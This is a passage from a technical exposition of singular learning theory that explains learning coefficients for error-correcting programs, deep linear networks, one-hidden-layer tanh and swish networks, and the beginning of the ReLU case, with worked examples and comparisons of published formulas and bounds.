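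A program that corrects its own errors still gives the right answer after a single misreading, so all the gᵢ are zero, and so is the Hessian. In the simplest case, with one entry misread with probability w, the loss grows like w² if the program fails after one misreading and like w⁴ if it fails only after two, which lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/4. Murfet and Troiani use error correction to derive upper bounds on λ for real programs.

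This complicates the conjecture. Two programs that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients, so λ is not determined by the function alone. Error correction usually requires redundancy, which makes a program longer but can make its λ smaller. Among programs that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner in this setting gives more posterior probability to robust ones, and the most robust program need not be the shortest.

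Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, bring both notions of simplicity into one formula. The Solomonoff distribution M assigns a probability to any string of data by adding up 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with that string. The quantity −log M is the length of an ideal code for the data, measured in natural-log units. For independent data and any model that a computer can evaluate and that satisfies Watanabe's conditions, they prove

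−log M(X₁…Xₙ) ≤ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term.

The right-hand side is the free energy up to a bounded term, so the proof needs a single program that can replace the Bayesian integral for every n. Troiani and Murfet construct a program that turns random bits into simulated data. It picks a coarse region of parameter space with the prior's probabilities and generates the first data point from the centre of that region. For later data points it moves to smaller and smaller parts of the region. The parts shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability of data point t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to less than π²/6 ≈ 1.64, however many data points there are.

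The bounded term includes the length of this program, which contains a description of the model, so λ and the description length contribute separately to the total. In a version of the w⁸ model with finitely many outputs and a random table of 1,000 bits, describing the table takes 1,000·log 2 ≈ 693 units. The table's lower λ saves (1/2 − 1/16)·log n, which is only about 6 units at a million observations. Data generated by the identity can be coded without the table, by a program that contains only the identity. The random table therefore remains far more complex in Kolmogorov's sense despite its lower λ, and the saving would exceed the length of the table's description only for an astronomically large n. The inequality also holds in only one direction. A low λ guarantees a short code apart from the description of the model, but a high λ does not rule out that a different program describes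 the same data more briefly.

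## Deep linear networks, where the exact value is known

An exact formula gives the learning coefficient λ for deep linear networks of every width and depth. These networks have no nonlinearity between their weight matrices, so they can only compute linear maps. Even so, λ can be a tiny fraction of half the parameter count, and adding layers can reduce λ.

### Why the loss is degenerate

A deep linear network with N weight matrices maps an input vector x to the prediction Wx, where W = W_N···W₁ is the product of the matrices. Layer 0 is the input, layer N is the output, and layer i has Hᵢ units, so Wᵢ has Hᵢ rows and Hᵢ₋₁ columns. Suppose the truth is y = Bx plus Gaussian noise, and let r be the rank of B, the number of independent directions in its output. The truth is realisable as long as no layer has fewer than r units.

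If the inputs vary in every direction, the excess loss K lies between two constant multiples of

‖W_N···W₁ − B‖²,

the sum of the squared errors in the entries of the product. The distribution of the inputs therefore affects neither λ nor m.

With a single matrix this loss is a quadratic bowl, the model is regular, and λ is half the number of entries. With a second matrix and a hidden layer that is wide enough, the network computes exactly the same linear maps as before, but each map now has infinitely many parameter settings. For any invertible matrix P,

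W₂W₁ = (W₂P)(P⁻¹W₁),

so P changes both matrices and leaves the product alone. Ten square matrices of width 100 have 100,000 parameters and nine places to insert such a P, each with 10,000 free entries. At a minimum where all ten matrices are invertible, 90,000 directions are therefore flat. The loss grows quadratically in the other 10,000, so the local coefficient is 5,000.

Counting flat directions gives λ at such a minimum, but not when B has less than full rank. In the smallest case, y = w₁w₂x with a true slope of 0, the minima form two crossing lines. In wider networks they form many intersecting sets of different dimensions, and λ depends on all of them.

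### Two matrices

Statisticians call the two-matrix model reduced-rank regression, because a narrow hidden layer limits the rank of the map. Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, a paper written with Watanabe, found λ and m for all widths and all true ranks. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, restate the result for a network with additional outputs. Without those outputs, it has four cases:

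| Case | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| H₀ + H₁ < H₂ + r | [H₀H₁ + r(H₂ − H₁)]/2 | 1 |
| H₂ + H₁ < H₀ + r | [H₁H₂ + r(H₀ − H₁)]/2 | 1 |
| H₀ + H₂ < H₁ + r | H₀H₂/2 | 1 |
| all others, H₀ + H₁ + H₂ + r even | [2(H₁ + r)(H₀ + H₂) − (H₀ − H₂)² − (H₁ + r)²]/8 | 1 |
| all others, H₀ + H₁ + H₂ + r odd | the same, plus 1/8 | 2 |

In the third row, the hidden layer is very wide, and λ is half the number of entries of B, as it would be if the network had only one matrix. Widening the hidden layer further adds parameters without changing λ.

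Two 2×2 matrices with a true map of zero belong to the fourth row. The network has 8 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 4. Instead,

λ = [2·2·4 − 0 − 4]/8 = 3/2,

a value that a general upper bound for three-layer networks misses.

The geometry explains the value 3/2. The product W₂W₁ is zero if W₁ = 0, if W₂ = 0, or if both matrices have rank at most 1 and W₂ sends every output of W₁ to zero. The first two cases each impose four conditions on the parameters, but the third imposes only three. One condition, a zero determinant, reduces W₁ to rank 1, so that all its outputs lie on a line, and two more make W₂ vanish on that line. Near a typical point of this third set, the loss behaves like a sum of three squares, so the local coefficient is 3/2 and the global coefficient is at most 3/2. This argument does not rule out a lower λ where the three sets meet, but the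 theorem does.

Hayashi and Sawada also consider a network whose hidden units must match observed quantities. In a concept bottleneck model, the hidden units might stand for the clinical findings that a doctor reads off an x-ray. The training data then contain the correct hidden values, so inserting a matrix P between the layers would make the network's hidden values wrong. They conclude that this model is regular, with λ = H₁(H₀ + H₂)/2. For two 2×2 matrices this is 4, while the ordinary network has λ = 2 if the true map has full rank. Their proof requires the rows of the true first matrix to be linearly independent, but the theorem does not state this condition. If that matrix is zero in the 2×2 example, nothing constrains W₂, and λ is 2 instead of 4.

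### The formula for any depth

Aoyagi extended the result to any number of matrices in 2024. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the formula again, in terms of the surplus width of each layer,

Δᵢ = Hᵢ − r,

which is the number of units beyond those that the true map needs. Only the narrower layers enter the formula directly. Σ denotes the set of these layers, and ℓ is the number of layers in Σ minus one. Three conditions determine Σ:

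1. Every layer in Σ has a smaller surplus than every layer outside it.
2. For each layer in Σ, the surpluses in Σ add up to at least ℓ times that layer's surplus.
3. For each layer outside Σ, they add up to less than ℓ times that layer's surplus.

One can find Σ by sorting the surpluses from smallest to largest and taking the longest initial stretch whose sum is at least ℓ times its last member.

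Let S be the sum of the surpluses in Σ and Q the sum of their squares. Let c be the smallest integer that is at least S/ℓ, and set a = S − (c − 1)·ℓ. This a is the remainder when ℓ divides S, except that an exact division gives a = ℓ rather than 0. Then

λ = r(H₀ + H_N − r)/2 + [S² + a(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The first term is half the dimension of the set of all matrices of rank r, so it is the part of λ that comes from specifying the true map. The other terms come from the surplus width. If some layer has exactly r units, these terms sum to zero and λ equals the first term.

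For two 2×2 matrices and a true map of zero, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Since r = 0, the first term is 0 and the three surpluses are 2, 2 and 2.
2. Their sum, 6, is at least 2·2, so Σ contains all three layers and ℓ = 2.
3. S/ℓ = 3, so c = 3 and a = 6 − 2·2 = 2. The term a(ℓ − a) is 0.
4. λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2, and m = 1.

This agrees with the 2005 result. If the true map has rank 1, the first term is 3/2 and the three surpluses, each equal to 1, add 1/2, so λ = 2 with m = 2. At full rank, λ is also 2, but m = 1.

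For example, in a network with widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13 and r = 0, the surpluses equal the widths. The four smallest add up to 31, which is at least 3·9 = 27 but less than 3·12 = 36, so Σ consists of the layers of width 7, 7, 8 and 9. The formula then gives λ = 19.5 for a network of 441 parameters. Increasing the two widest layers to 1,000 units each would add over a million parameters without changing λ.

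*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states the third condition with the largest surplus outside Σ, but the condition has to hold for every layer outside Σ. In this network, the paper's version would also allow the layers of width 7, 7 and 8 as Σ, since 22 is less than 2·13, and that choice would give λ = 20.

When the true map is zero, λ does not depend on the order of the layer widths, although the parameter count does. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) prove this in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* and describe it as surprising. For example, a network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has 10 parameters and one with widths 2, 3 and 2 has 12, but λ is 2 for both. When the true map has higher rank, λ also depends on which widths are the input and output, because of the first term.

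Aoyagi also covers networks with biases, which are constants added to the units of each layer after the input. Together, the biases raise λ by half the number of output units. Hidden biases add nothing to this because they only shift the output by a constant, which the output biases can already do. In a network of ten 100 × 100 matrices, the 1,000 biases add only 50 to λ.

### Why depth lowers the coefficient

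For N square matrices of width H and a true map of zero, every surplus is H, Σ contains all the layers, and ℓ = N. The formula becomes

λ = (N + 1)H²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N),

where the second term vanishes if N divides H. The table gives the values for H = 100.

| Matrices | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 1 |
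| 3 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,333.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,525 | 90,001 |

Each extra matrix adds 10,000 parameters, yet λ falls. The reason is that a longer product can be zero in cheaper ways. The input has H independent directions, and each of them has to be lost at one matrix or another. Let eᵢ be the number of directions lost at Wᵢ, so that the eᵢ add up to H. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the corresponding set of minima has codimension

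½·(H² + e₁² + … + e_N²),

where the codimension is the number of independent conditions that define the set. They also show that λ is half the smallest codimension. The sum of squares is smallest when the matrices share the losses as equally as possible.

A single matrix must lose all 100 directions, so e₁ = 100 and λ = 5,000. Two matrices lose 50 each, so the codimension is 7,500 and λ = 3,750. Ten matrices lose 10 each, and λ = 2,750. With three matrices, the shares are 34, 33 and 33. The remainder a, here 1, is the number of matrices with the larger share, and the term a(N − a)/(4N) is the amount that unequal shares add to λ.

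Once there are 100 matrices, each loses a single direction, and the loss can't be divided more finely. λ then stays at H(H + 1)/4 = 2,525 as more matrices are added. The main term of the formula keeps falling towards 2,500, but the remainder term grows by the same amount.

So the parameter count here overstates complexity and also moves in the wrong direction as depth increases. By the λ/n theorem, a Bayesian learner with ten matrices eventually has 55 per cent of the error of a learner with one, although it has ten times as many parameters and both can represent the same maps. The error is lower because depth enlarges the share of parameter space near maps of low rank.

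The advantage disappears if the true map has full rank. With ten matrices of width 100, λ rises from 2,750 at rank 0 to 3,177.5 at rank 10, 4,437.5 at rank 50 and 5,000 at rank 100. With one matrix, λ is 5,000 at every rank. In this family, a lower λ does go with a simpler true map, if simplicity is measured by rank. Skalse argued that such a link needs an analysis of the particular model, and that analysis exists for deep linear networks.

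The last row of the table also shows that an exact λ can reveal little about the free energy at a realistic n. With 1,000 matrices and a million observations, λ·log n is about 35,000, but the multiplicity term (m − 1)·log log n is about 236,000. Subtracting the second from the first gives about −201,000, but the expected free energy cannot be lower than the expected loss of the true distribution. The remainder, which stays bounded as n grows, must therefore average at least 201,000. The λ·log n and multiplicity terms become equal only at about 10⁸⁰ observations.

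### Different minima of the same network

Aoyagi's formula gives only the global coefficient. To find the value at a particular minimum, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi study what happens when each layer changes its coordinates. An invertible matrix Pᵢ for every layer turns Wᵢ into

PᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹.

In the product, all the P matrices cancel except P₀ and P_N, which turn B into another map of the same rank. These changes form a group, and two parameter settings belong to the same orbit if one of these changes turns one setting into the other. Each change is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so λ and m are the same throughout an orbit, provided the true map changes with the parameters.

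The infinitely many parameter settings form only finitely many orbits. A rank pattern identifies each orbit by listing the layer widths and the rank of every product of consecutive matrices, such as W₁, W₂W₁ and W₃W₂. Two 2×2 matrices with product zero have six possible patterns, which the next table combines into four rows.

| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Smallest codimension nearby | Local coefficient |
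|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3/2 |
| 1 or 0 | 0 or 1, one matrix being zero | 3 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3/2 |
| 2 or 0 | 0 or 2, one matrix being zero | 4 | 2 |

All of these minima compute the zero map. If W₁ is invertible and W₂ is zero, the product stays zero only if W₂ stays zero, so the loss behaves like the sum of the four squared entries of W₂, and the coefficient is 2. The posterior share of the other minima relative to minima of this kind grows roughly like √n.

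The difference is larger in bigger networks. In the network of ten matrices of width 100, the local coefficient is 5,000 if W₁ is zero and the other nine matrices are invertible. It is 2,750 if each matrix loses ten directions in the arrangement that gives the lowest coefficient. Knowing the architecture, the data and the function that a trained network computes is therefore not enough to determine its local coefficient to within a factor of 1.8.

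In every row of the table, the local coefficient is half the smallest codimension among the sets of minima that pass through the point. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove this rule for the global coefficient and expect, but do not prove, that it holds locally. Hitchcock and Hoogland state it as a theorem for networks with layers of equal width and use it to calculate local coefficients. For many minima, the rule follows from two general bounds. A local coefficient is at most half the local codimension, and at a global minimum it is at least the global coefficient. These bounds are equal if the minimum lies on one of the sets of largest dimension.

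Hitchcock and Hoogland distinguish special minima from generic ones. At a special minimum, every product of consecutive matrices has rank r, the lowest rank compatible with the true map. They construct one by giving each matrix r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a generic minimum, they choose the number of ones in each matrix at random and shuffle its rows and columns, starting again if the product of the matrices is zero. In both cases, they then apply a random change of coordinates.

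Special minima are where the different sets of minima meet, so they always have the global coefficient. The name is slightly misleading because other minima can have the same λ. For two 2×2 matrices and a true map of zero, the special minimum is the origin, where λ = 3/2, but λ is also 3/2 at a typical point where both matrices have rank 1. Sometimes only the multiplicity differs. Let the true map be B, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0. If W₁ = W₂ = B, the minimum is special, and after a change of coordinates the loss behaves like three squares plus u²v², so λ = 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 and m = 2. If W₁ = B and W₂ is the identity, the loss behaves like four squares, so λ is again 2 but m = 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland write that special minima have a multiplicity above 1, which is true in this example but not at the origin in the previous one, where m = 1.

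The distinction matters when testing a sampler on these networks, because Aoyagi's value is exact at a special minimum but only a lower bound at an arbitrary one. Finding the local coefficient of a generic minimum requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could do only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. For special minima, they went up to about 100 million.

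### What linear networks leave out

For a general analytic loss, λ can be less than half the codimension of the set of minima. For example, the minima of w₁²w₂⁴ have codimension 1, but λ is 1/4. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because their global coefficient is never less than half the codimension.

A chain of L single weights with a true slope of 0 has the loss w₁²w₂²···w_L² and a coefficient of 1/2 at every L. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) notes this value and uses such chains to test a method that measures how the loss grows along individual directions. The loss can be extremely flat near the origin. If all the weights equal t, it is t^(2L), and a one-parameter model with that loss would have a coefficient of only 1/(2L). But the chain also has many points near the origin where only one weight is zero and the loss grows quadratically, and these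 dominate the volume of low-loss parameters. The flatness of the origin raises the multiplicity to L but does not lower λ.

Wide linear networks were harder for the method because their sets of minima cross in directions that combine many weights. For trained networks with layers of 20, h, h and 20 units, *Measuring Dead Directions* gives an interval that contains λ, but its lower end can never exceed 1/2, while λ is in the hundreds. Without Aoyagi's formula, λ would be difficult to measure even for this apparently simple family.

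Networks with nonlinear units can be more degenerate than this, as in Watanabe's three-weight network with the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its minima form two lines, so they have codimension 2. A mildly singular model with minima of that codimension would have λ = 1, but this network has λ = 3/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn against applying results from linear networks to other models without accounting for this difference.

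Linear networks are more redundant than nonlinear ones in another respect. One can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers without changing the function, but a ReLU layer in general permits only reordering its units and rescaling each by a positive factor. With ten matrices of width 100, a linear network has 90,000 flat directions everywhere in parameter space, while a ReLU network has 900. A ReLU network can gain further flat directions in particular places. If a unit is inactive on all the data, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the output on that data, and a layer whose units are always active behaves like a linear layer. Because these effects oppose each other, the coefficient of a linear network is neither an upper nor a lower bound for a nonlinear network of the same shape.

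The effect of depth does not carry over directly to nonlinear networks either, because an extra nonlinear layer usually changes the set of functions as well as how the parameters represent them. Adding a square matrix to a deep linear network leaves the set of linear maps unchanged, so λ falls only because the parameters represent those maps differently.

The formula requires the exact rank of the true map B, which nobody knows for real data. λ jumps when the rank changes, however small the entries of B are. If B is 0.001 times the identity matrix of width 100, it has full rank and λ is 5,000 at every depth. But with inputs and noise of unit variance, distinguishing each of B's directions from zero takes on the order of a million observations. With far fewer, a ten-matrix network learns much as it would if B were zero and λ were 2,750.

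## Networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations

With a nonlinear activation such as tanh, mathematicians know λ exactly for far fewer network shapes than in the linear case. For three-layer networks with a smooth activation, exact values exist for a single input and for up to four hidden units. An upper bound from March 2026 covers most other cases.

### Spare hidden units

The model is

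Y = A·σ(BX) + Gaussian noise,

with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs. Row i of B holds the incoming weights bᵢ of hidden unit i, and column i of A holds its outgoing weights aᵢ, so there are H(M + N) parameters. The activation σ is analytic, with σ(0) = 0. Suppose that the truth is a network of the same kind that needs only H* hidden units. The other H − H* units are spare.

A spare unit has no effect if either its incoming or its outgoing weights are all zero, whatever the others are. Two spare units with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other. A spare unit can also have the same incoming weights as a true unit, with the true unit's outgoing weights split between them. Each case gives a different set of best parameters, and these sets intersect.

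How flat the loss is where they cross depends on the Taylor expansion of σ. With one input and one output, a unit contributes

a·σ(bx) = c₁·ab·x + c₂·ab²·x² + c₃·ab³·x³ + … ,

where tanh has only the odd terms. If the true function is zero, every coefficient must vanish after summing over the units. Aoyagi shows that the loss lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients, so for tanh it behaves like

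(Σ aᵢbᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢbᵢ³)² + (Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵)² + … .

The sizes of the constants c₁, c₃, … don't matter here. All that matters is which of them are nonzero.

For a single tanh unit, the loss is a²b² to leading order, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the activation were σ(t) = t², the loss would be a²b⁴ and λ would be 1/4. With several units, the sum Σaᵢbᵢ can be zero even when the individual products aᵢbᵢ are not, and higher-order terms then determine how fast the loss grows.

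### Exact values for tanh

A Vandermonde matrix contains successive powers of several numbers. The sums above come from multiplying the outgoing weights by such a matrix of powers of the incoming weights, so Aoyagi calls the points where all the sums are zero Vandermonde matrix-type singularities. These singularities also occur in mixtures of normal distributions. The orders in the expansion must be equally spaced, as they are for tanh (1, 3, 5, …) and eˣ − 1 (1, 2, 3, …).

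Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, gives the exact coefficient for networks with one input. For H tanh units, M outputs and a true function of zero, it is

λ = [M·k(k + 1) + H] / [2(2k + 1)],

where k is the largest integer with M·k² ≤ H. The multiplicity is 2 if M·k² = H and k is at least 1, and otherwise it is 1.

With one output and H = k² units, this simplifies to λ = √H/2, so quadrupling the number of spare units only doubles λ. A network with 100 tanh units has 200 parameters, but if the true function is zero, its λ is 5, the same as a regular model with 10 parameters.

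When the true network has hidden units, λ depends on the incoming weights of the model's spare units. Aoyagi proves that the local coefficient is a sum with one contribution from each group of units that share the same incoming weights. For tanh, weights that differ only in sign count as the same. The next table applies the formula to a network with four tanh units, one input and one output, when the true function needs only one unit. Half the network's parameter count is 4.

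| Position of the three spare units | Local coefficient |
|---|---|
| all copy the true unit | 5/3 |
| all have incoming weight 0 | 11/6 |
| one copies the true unit, two have incoming weight 0 | 23/12 |
| two copy the true unit, one has incoming weight 0 | 2 |
| separate nonzero incoming weights, outgoing weights 0 | 5/2 |

The smallest entry, 5/3, is the global coefficient, so the posterior of this network eventually concentrates where all four units are copies of one another. With one output, copying gives the lower coefficient for up to eight spare tanh units, the two positions tie at nine, and an incoming weight of zero gives the lower coefficient for ten or more.

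For several inputs, the 2010 paper gives only upper bounds, which Aoyagi conjectured were exact. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) gives exact formulas for one to four hidden units with any number of inputs and outputs. For tanh networks with two inputs, two outputs and a true function of zero, these formulas agree with the conjecture for two hidden units (λ = 5/3) and three (λ = 7/3). With four units, the 2010 bound is 3 but the exact value is 8/3, so the conjecture is false.

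### A formula for nonsingular points

Aoyagi's formulas do not apply to activations whose orders rise in unequal steps, such as swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and GELU, which both have the orders 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Yuki Kurumadani looked for a method that needs less special structure, beginning in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) with models that are singular in a simple way. In these models, some parameters have no first-order effect on the distribution, but at some higher order they have an effect that changes in the other parameters cannot reproduce.

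The second paper, Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, extends the method to points near which the best parameters form a single smooth surface. Most of the best parameters are of this kind. Let c be the codimension of the surface, r the rank of the Fisher information matrix, and p the order at which the remaining c − r directions first have an effect of their own. The local coefficient is then

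λ = ½ · [r + (c − r)/p],

provided that the effect at order p is nonzero in each of those directions. If it vanishes in some of them, the formula gives an upper bound.

For example, suppose a model picks one of two coins, each about half the time, and tosses it twice, while the true data come from a single fair coin. The model matches the truth only if both coins are fair, so c = 2. The average bias of the coins changes the probabilities at first order, and the difference between their biases changes them only at second order, so r = 1, p = 2 and λ = 3/4.

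For tanh units with one input, one output and a true function of zero, the formula applies where all incoming weights are zero and the outgoing weights have general nonzero values. There, c = H, r = 1 and p = 3. For three units, the formula gives the exact value, 5/6. For 100 units, it gives 17, far above the exact value of 5. The formula assumes that the loss grows at third order in all the remaining directions, but in a large network many combinations of weights also cancel the third-order term, and their effect appears only at fifth order or higher.

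### Kurumadani's bound

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the most general result so far. Its upper bound applies at the singular point where the true units have their true weights and all weights of the spare units are zero. This bound is also an upper bound on the global coefficient.

Kurumadani explains the formula as a purchase. A shop has shelves numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shelf j holds sⱼ items at a price of pⱼ each, with the cheapest shelf first. A customer wants D items, has a budget of G, and buys as many as possible, starting with the cheapest. Fractions of an item are allowed. The bound is

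2λ ≤ r + the number of items bought.

For a network with a non-polynomial activation, the quantities are:

- r = (M + N)·H*, the number of parameters of the true units;
- D = M·(H − H*), the number of outgoing weights of the spare units;
- G = N·(H − H*), the number of incoming weights of the spare units;
- p₁, p₂, … = the orders at which the derivative of σ at zero is nonzero;
- sⱼ = M times the number of monomials of degree pⱼ in N variables, which is (pⱼ + N − 1)! / [pⱼ!·(N − 1)!].

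To write the number of items as a formula, ignore the budget at first. Let vⱼ be the number of items the customer would take from shelf j, and let L be the shelf on which the demand is met. Then let K be the last shelf up to which the budget covers everything wanted, with K = 0 if it doesn't cover the first. If K is less than L,

λ ≤ r/2 + ½ · [v₁ + … + v_K + (G − p₁v₁ − … − p_K·v_K) / p_(K+1)],

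and if K = L,

λ ≤ r/2 + ½ · (v₁ + … + v_L).

In the bound on the learning coefficient, hidden units that the true network needs contribute in full, as in a regular model, while spare units contribute less. The bound is smaller for activations with wider gaps between the orders of the nonzero terms in their Taylor series.

Suppose a network has one input, one output and three hidden units, and the true function is zero everywhere. Then r = 0. In the shopping analogy, the customer wants three items and has a budget of 3, and each shelf holds one item.

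- For tanh the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first item leaves a budget of 2, which buys two thirds of the second. The total is 5/3, so λ ≤ 5/6.
- For swish the prices are 1, 2, 4 and so on. The first two items use up the whole budget, so λ ≤ 1.

Half the parameter count is 3 in both cases. For tanh, 5/6 is also the exact value by Aoyagi's formula. For swish, 1 is only an upper bound. Leaving the first-order term out of the loss cannot raise λ, so the coefficient without that term is a lower bound. The remaining terms have orders 2, 4, 6 and so on, for which Aoyagi's one-input formula gives 5/8. The local coefficient of the swish network at this point is therefore between 5/8 and 1.

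The next table compares the results for larger networks with one input, one output and a true function of zero.

| Hidden units | Half the parameters | tanh, nonsingular-point formula | tanh, exact | swish, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 11/6 | 3/2 | 5/3 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 5 | 5.225 |

For tanh networks with one input, the 2026 bound gives the exact value at every size if we also consider the point where the spare units copy a true unit. Aoyagi notes that Drton and Plummer's singular BIC, which uses learning coefficients in place of d/2, also works with upper bounds.

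### Why the calculation gives a bound

The volume law explains where the budget comes from. In the example with three tanh units, suppose that the incoming weights have a size of about t. This restricts them to a share of about t³ of their space. The loss is at most ε only if three combinations of the outgoing weights are smaller than about √ε/t, √ε/t³ and √ε/t⁵. If t = ε^(1/6), the second and third conditions allow almost any value, and the first leaves a share of ε^(1/3). The volume is therefore about

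ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/3) = ε^(5/6).

This choice of t gives the lowest exponent because smaller incoming weights would take up less volume and larger ones would restrict the outgoing weights more.

Kurumadani's proof reaches the same number by a series of blow-ups. A blow-up is a change of coordinates that replaces several parameters by one common size and their ratios to it, like the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ that resolves the bowl w₁² + w₂². Without a true unit, the main steps are:

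1. Set b₂ = b₁b₂′ and b₃ = b₁b₃′. The Jacobian is b₁² and the loss has the factor b₁², which gives the ratio (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2.
2. Replace the outgoing weights by the combinations u₁ = a₁ + a₂b₂′ + a₃b₃′, u₂ = a₁ + a₂b₂′³ + a₃b₃′³ and u₃, which has fifth powers instead. The loss then behaves like b₁²·(u₁² + b₁⁴u₂² + b₁⁸u₃²).
3. Set u₁ = b₁²u₁′. The Jacobian becomes b₁⁴ and the loss b₁⁶·(u₁′² + u₂² + b₁⁴u₃²), which gives the ratio 5/6.
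4. Set u₁′ = b₁²u₁″ and u₂ = b₁²u₂′. The Jacobian becomes b₁⁸ and the loss b₁¹⁰·(u₁″² + u₂′² + u₃²), which gives the ratio 9/10.
5. Blow up the bowl in the last bracket. This gives the ratio 3/2.

The smallest ratio is 5/6. Kurumadani works through the same case with one true unit added. The added unit raises every ratio by 1, so the smallest becomes 11/6, the value in the earlier table.

Step 2 is valid only if the new combinations determine the old outgoing weights. They do not if b₂′ or b₃′ is 0, 1 or −1, or if b₂′ = ±b₃′, which means that two units have equal or opposite incoming weights, or that one unit's incoming weight is negligible compared with b₁. The proof excludes these points and uses a single coordinate chart, near a point where the step is valid.

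The calculation therefore covers only part of the volume of near-optimal parameters, so the true exponent can be lower than the calculated one but not higher. If step 2 is valid for all nonzero incoming weights, the bound is exact. For tanh with one input, step 2 fails in some places, but Aoyagi's full resolution shows that λ is no lower there.

### Where the bound is loose

For a linear network with two square weight matrices of even width w and a true map of zero, the bound is w²/2, while the exact learning coefficient is 3w²/8.

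The gap arises because the proof leaves out the points where B is not invertible. With the activation σ(t) = t, there are only w² terms, all of degree 1, and the proof's count includes all of them. The step corresponding to step 2 requires B to be invertible, in which case AB = 0 forces all w² entries of A to be zero, which gives w²/2. But λ is lowest where A and B each have rank w/2, and B is not invertible there.

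The bound can also be loose for tanh networks with several inputs. For two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a true function of zero, the bound is 2, but Aoyagi's exact value is 5/3. With a third hidden unit, the bound of 7/3 is exact. The linear network with two 2×2 matrices has λ = 3/2, less than the 5/3 of the tanh network of the same shape, because its loss contains only the first-order terms of the tanh loss.

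This comparison holds more generally. If σ has a nonzero first derivative at zero and the true function is zero, the loss near the point where all weights are zero is at least a constant times ‖AB‖². The linear network of the same shape therefore gives a lower bound on the local coefficient there. Together with Kurumadani's upper bound, it confines the coefficient to an interval:

- With 100 inputs, 100 tanh units and 100 outputs, the local coefficient is between 3,750 and 5,000. Half the parameter count is 10,000.
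- With 784 inputs, 100 tanh units and 10 outputs, both bounds are 500, so the value is exact. Half the parameter count is 39,700.

In the second network, the 1,000 outgoing weights determine the coefficient, and the higher-order terms in the activation's Taylor expansion have no effect. These terms matter mainly when a network has few inputs relative to its number of outputs and spare units.

### What the method does not reach

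The bound holds if the functions that the true and spare units can add to the output are linearly independent. For non-polynomial analytic activations, Kurumadani proves this independence when the inputs have a positive density near zero and the true units have nonzero incoming weights, no two of them equal or opposite. Independence can fail when the inputs take only a few values. If a single input takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, then x³ = x, and all the terms in the Taylor series of tanh are multiples of x. The three-unit network with a true function of zero then has λ = 1/2 instead of 5/6.

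Polynomial activations satisfy the condition if the truth has no hidden units and the monomials of the inputs are independent. The condition can fail if the truth has hidden units. For example, with σ(t) = t² and one input, a small change in a true unit's outgoing weight, a small change in its incoming weight, and an active spare unit each add a multiple of x² to the output, so their effects are not independent. This cannot happen for tanh, because a true unit's output is not a polynomial. Kurumadani says that the theorem still applies to some polynomial networks with true units, but leaves a systematic treatment to later work.

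ReLU fails an earlier requirement, because it is not analytic.

Deeper networks are also left for later work. The theorem divides the redundant weights into two groups, and the proof turns one group into new coordinates and uses the other to set the scale. But in a network with two hidden layers, a signal passes through three groups of weights, and any of them can block it. This can matter a lot, since in the deep linear formula the lowest coefficient comes from sharing the losses among all the matrices.

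## ReLU and convolutional networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, but the methods that work for tanh and swish fail for ReLU because it has no Taylor series at zero. Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Shuya Nagayasu and Sumio Watanabe derived upper bounds for deep and convolutional networks, and some of these bounds do not depend on the spare layers.

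### Why the standard theory does not apply

Write (t)₊ for the larger of t and 0. Suppose the model is y = (x − b)₊ + noise, with x uniform between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 1/2. For b = 1/2 + t, the mean squared error is

t²/2 − 2t³/3 if t ≥ 0, and t²/2 − t³/3 if t < 0.

Averaging over the inputs smooths the kink but does not remove it. The cubic terms of the loss differ on the two sides of t = 0, so no single power series describes the loss around that point, and Hironaka's theorem does not apply. The learning coefficient λ is still 1/2 in this case, because the loss lies between two multiples of t².

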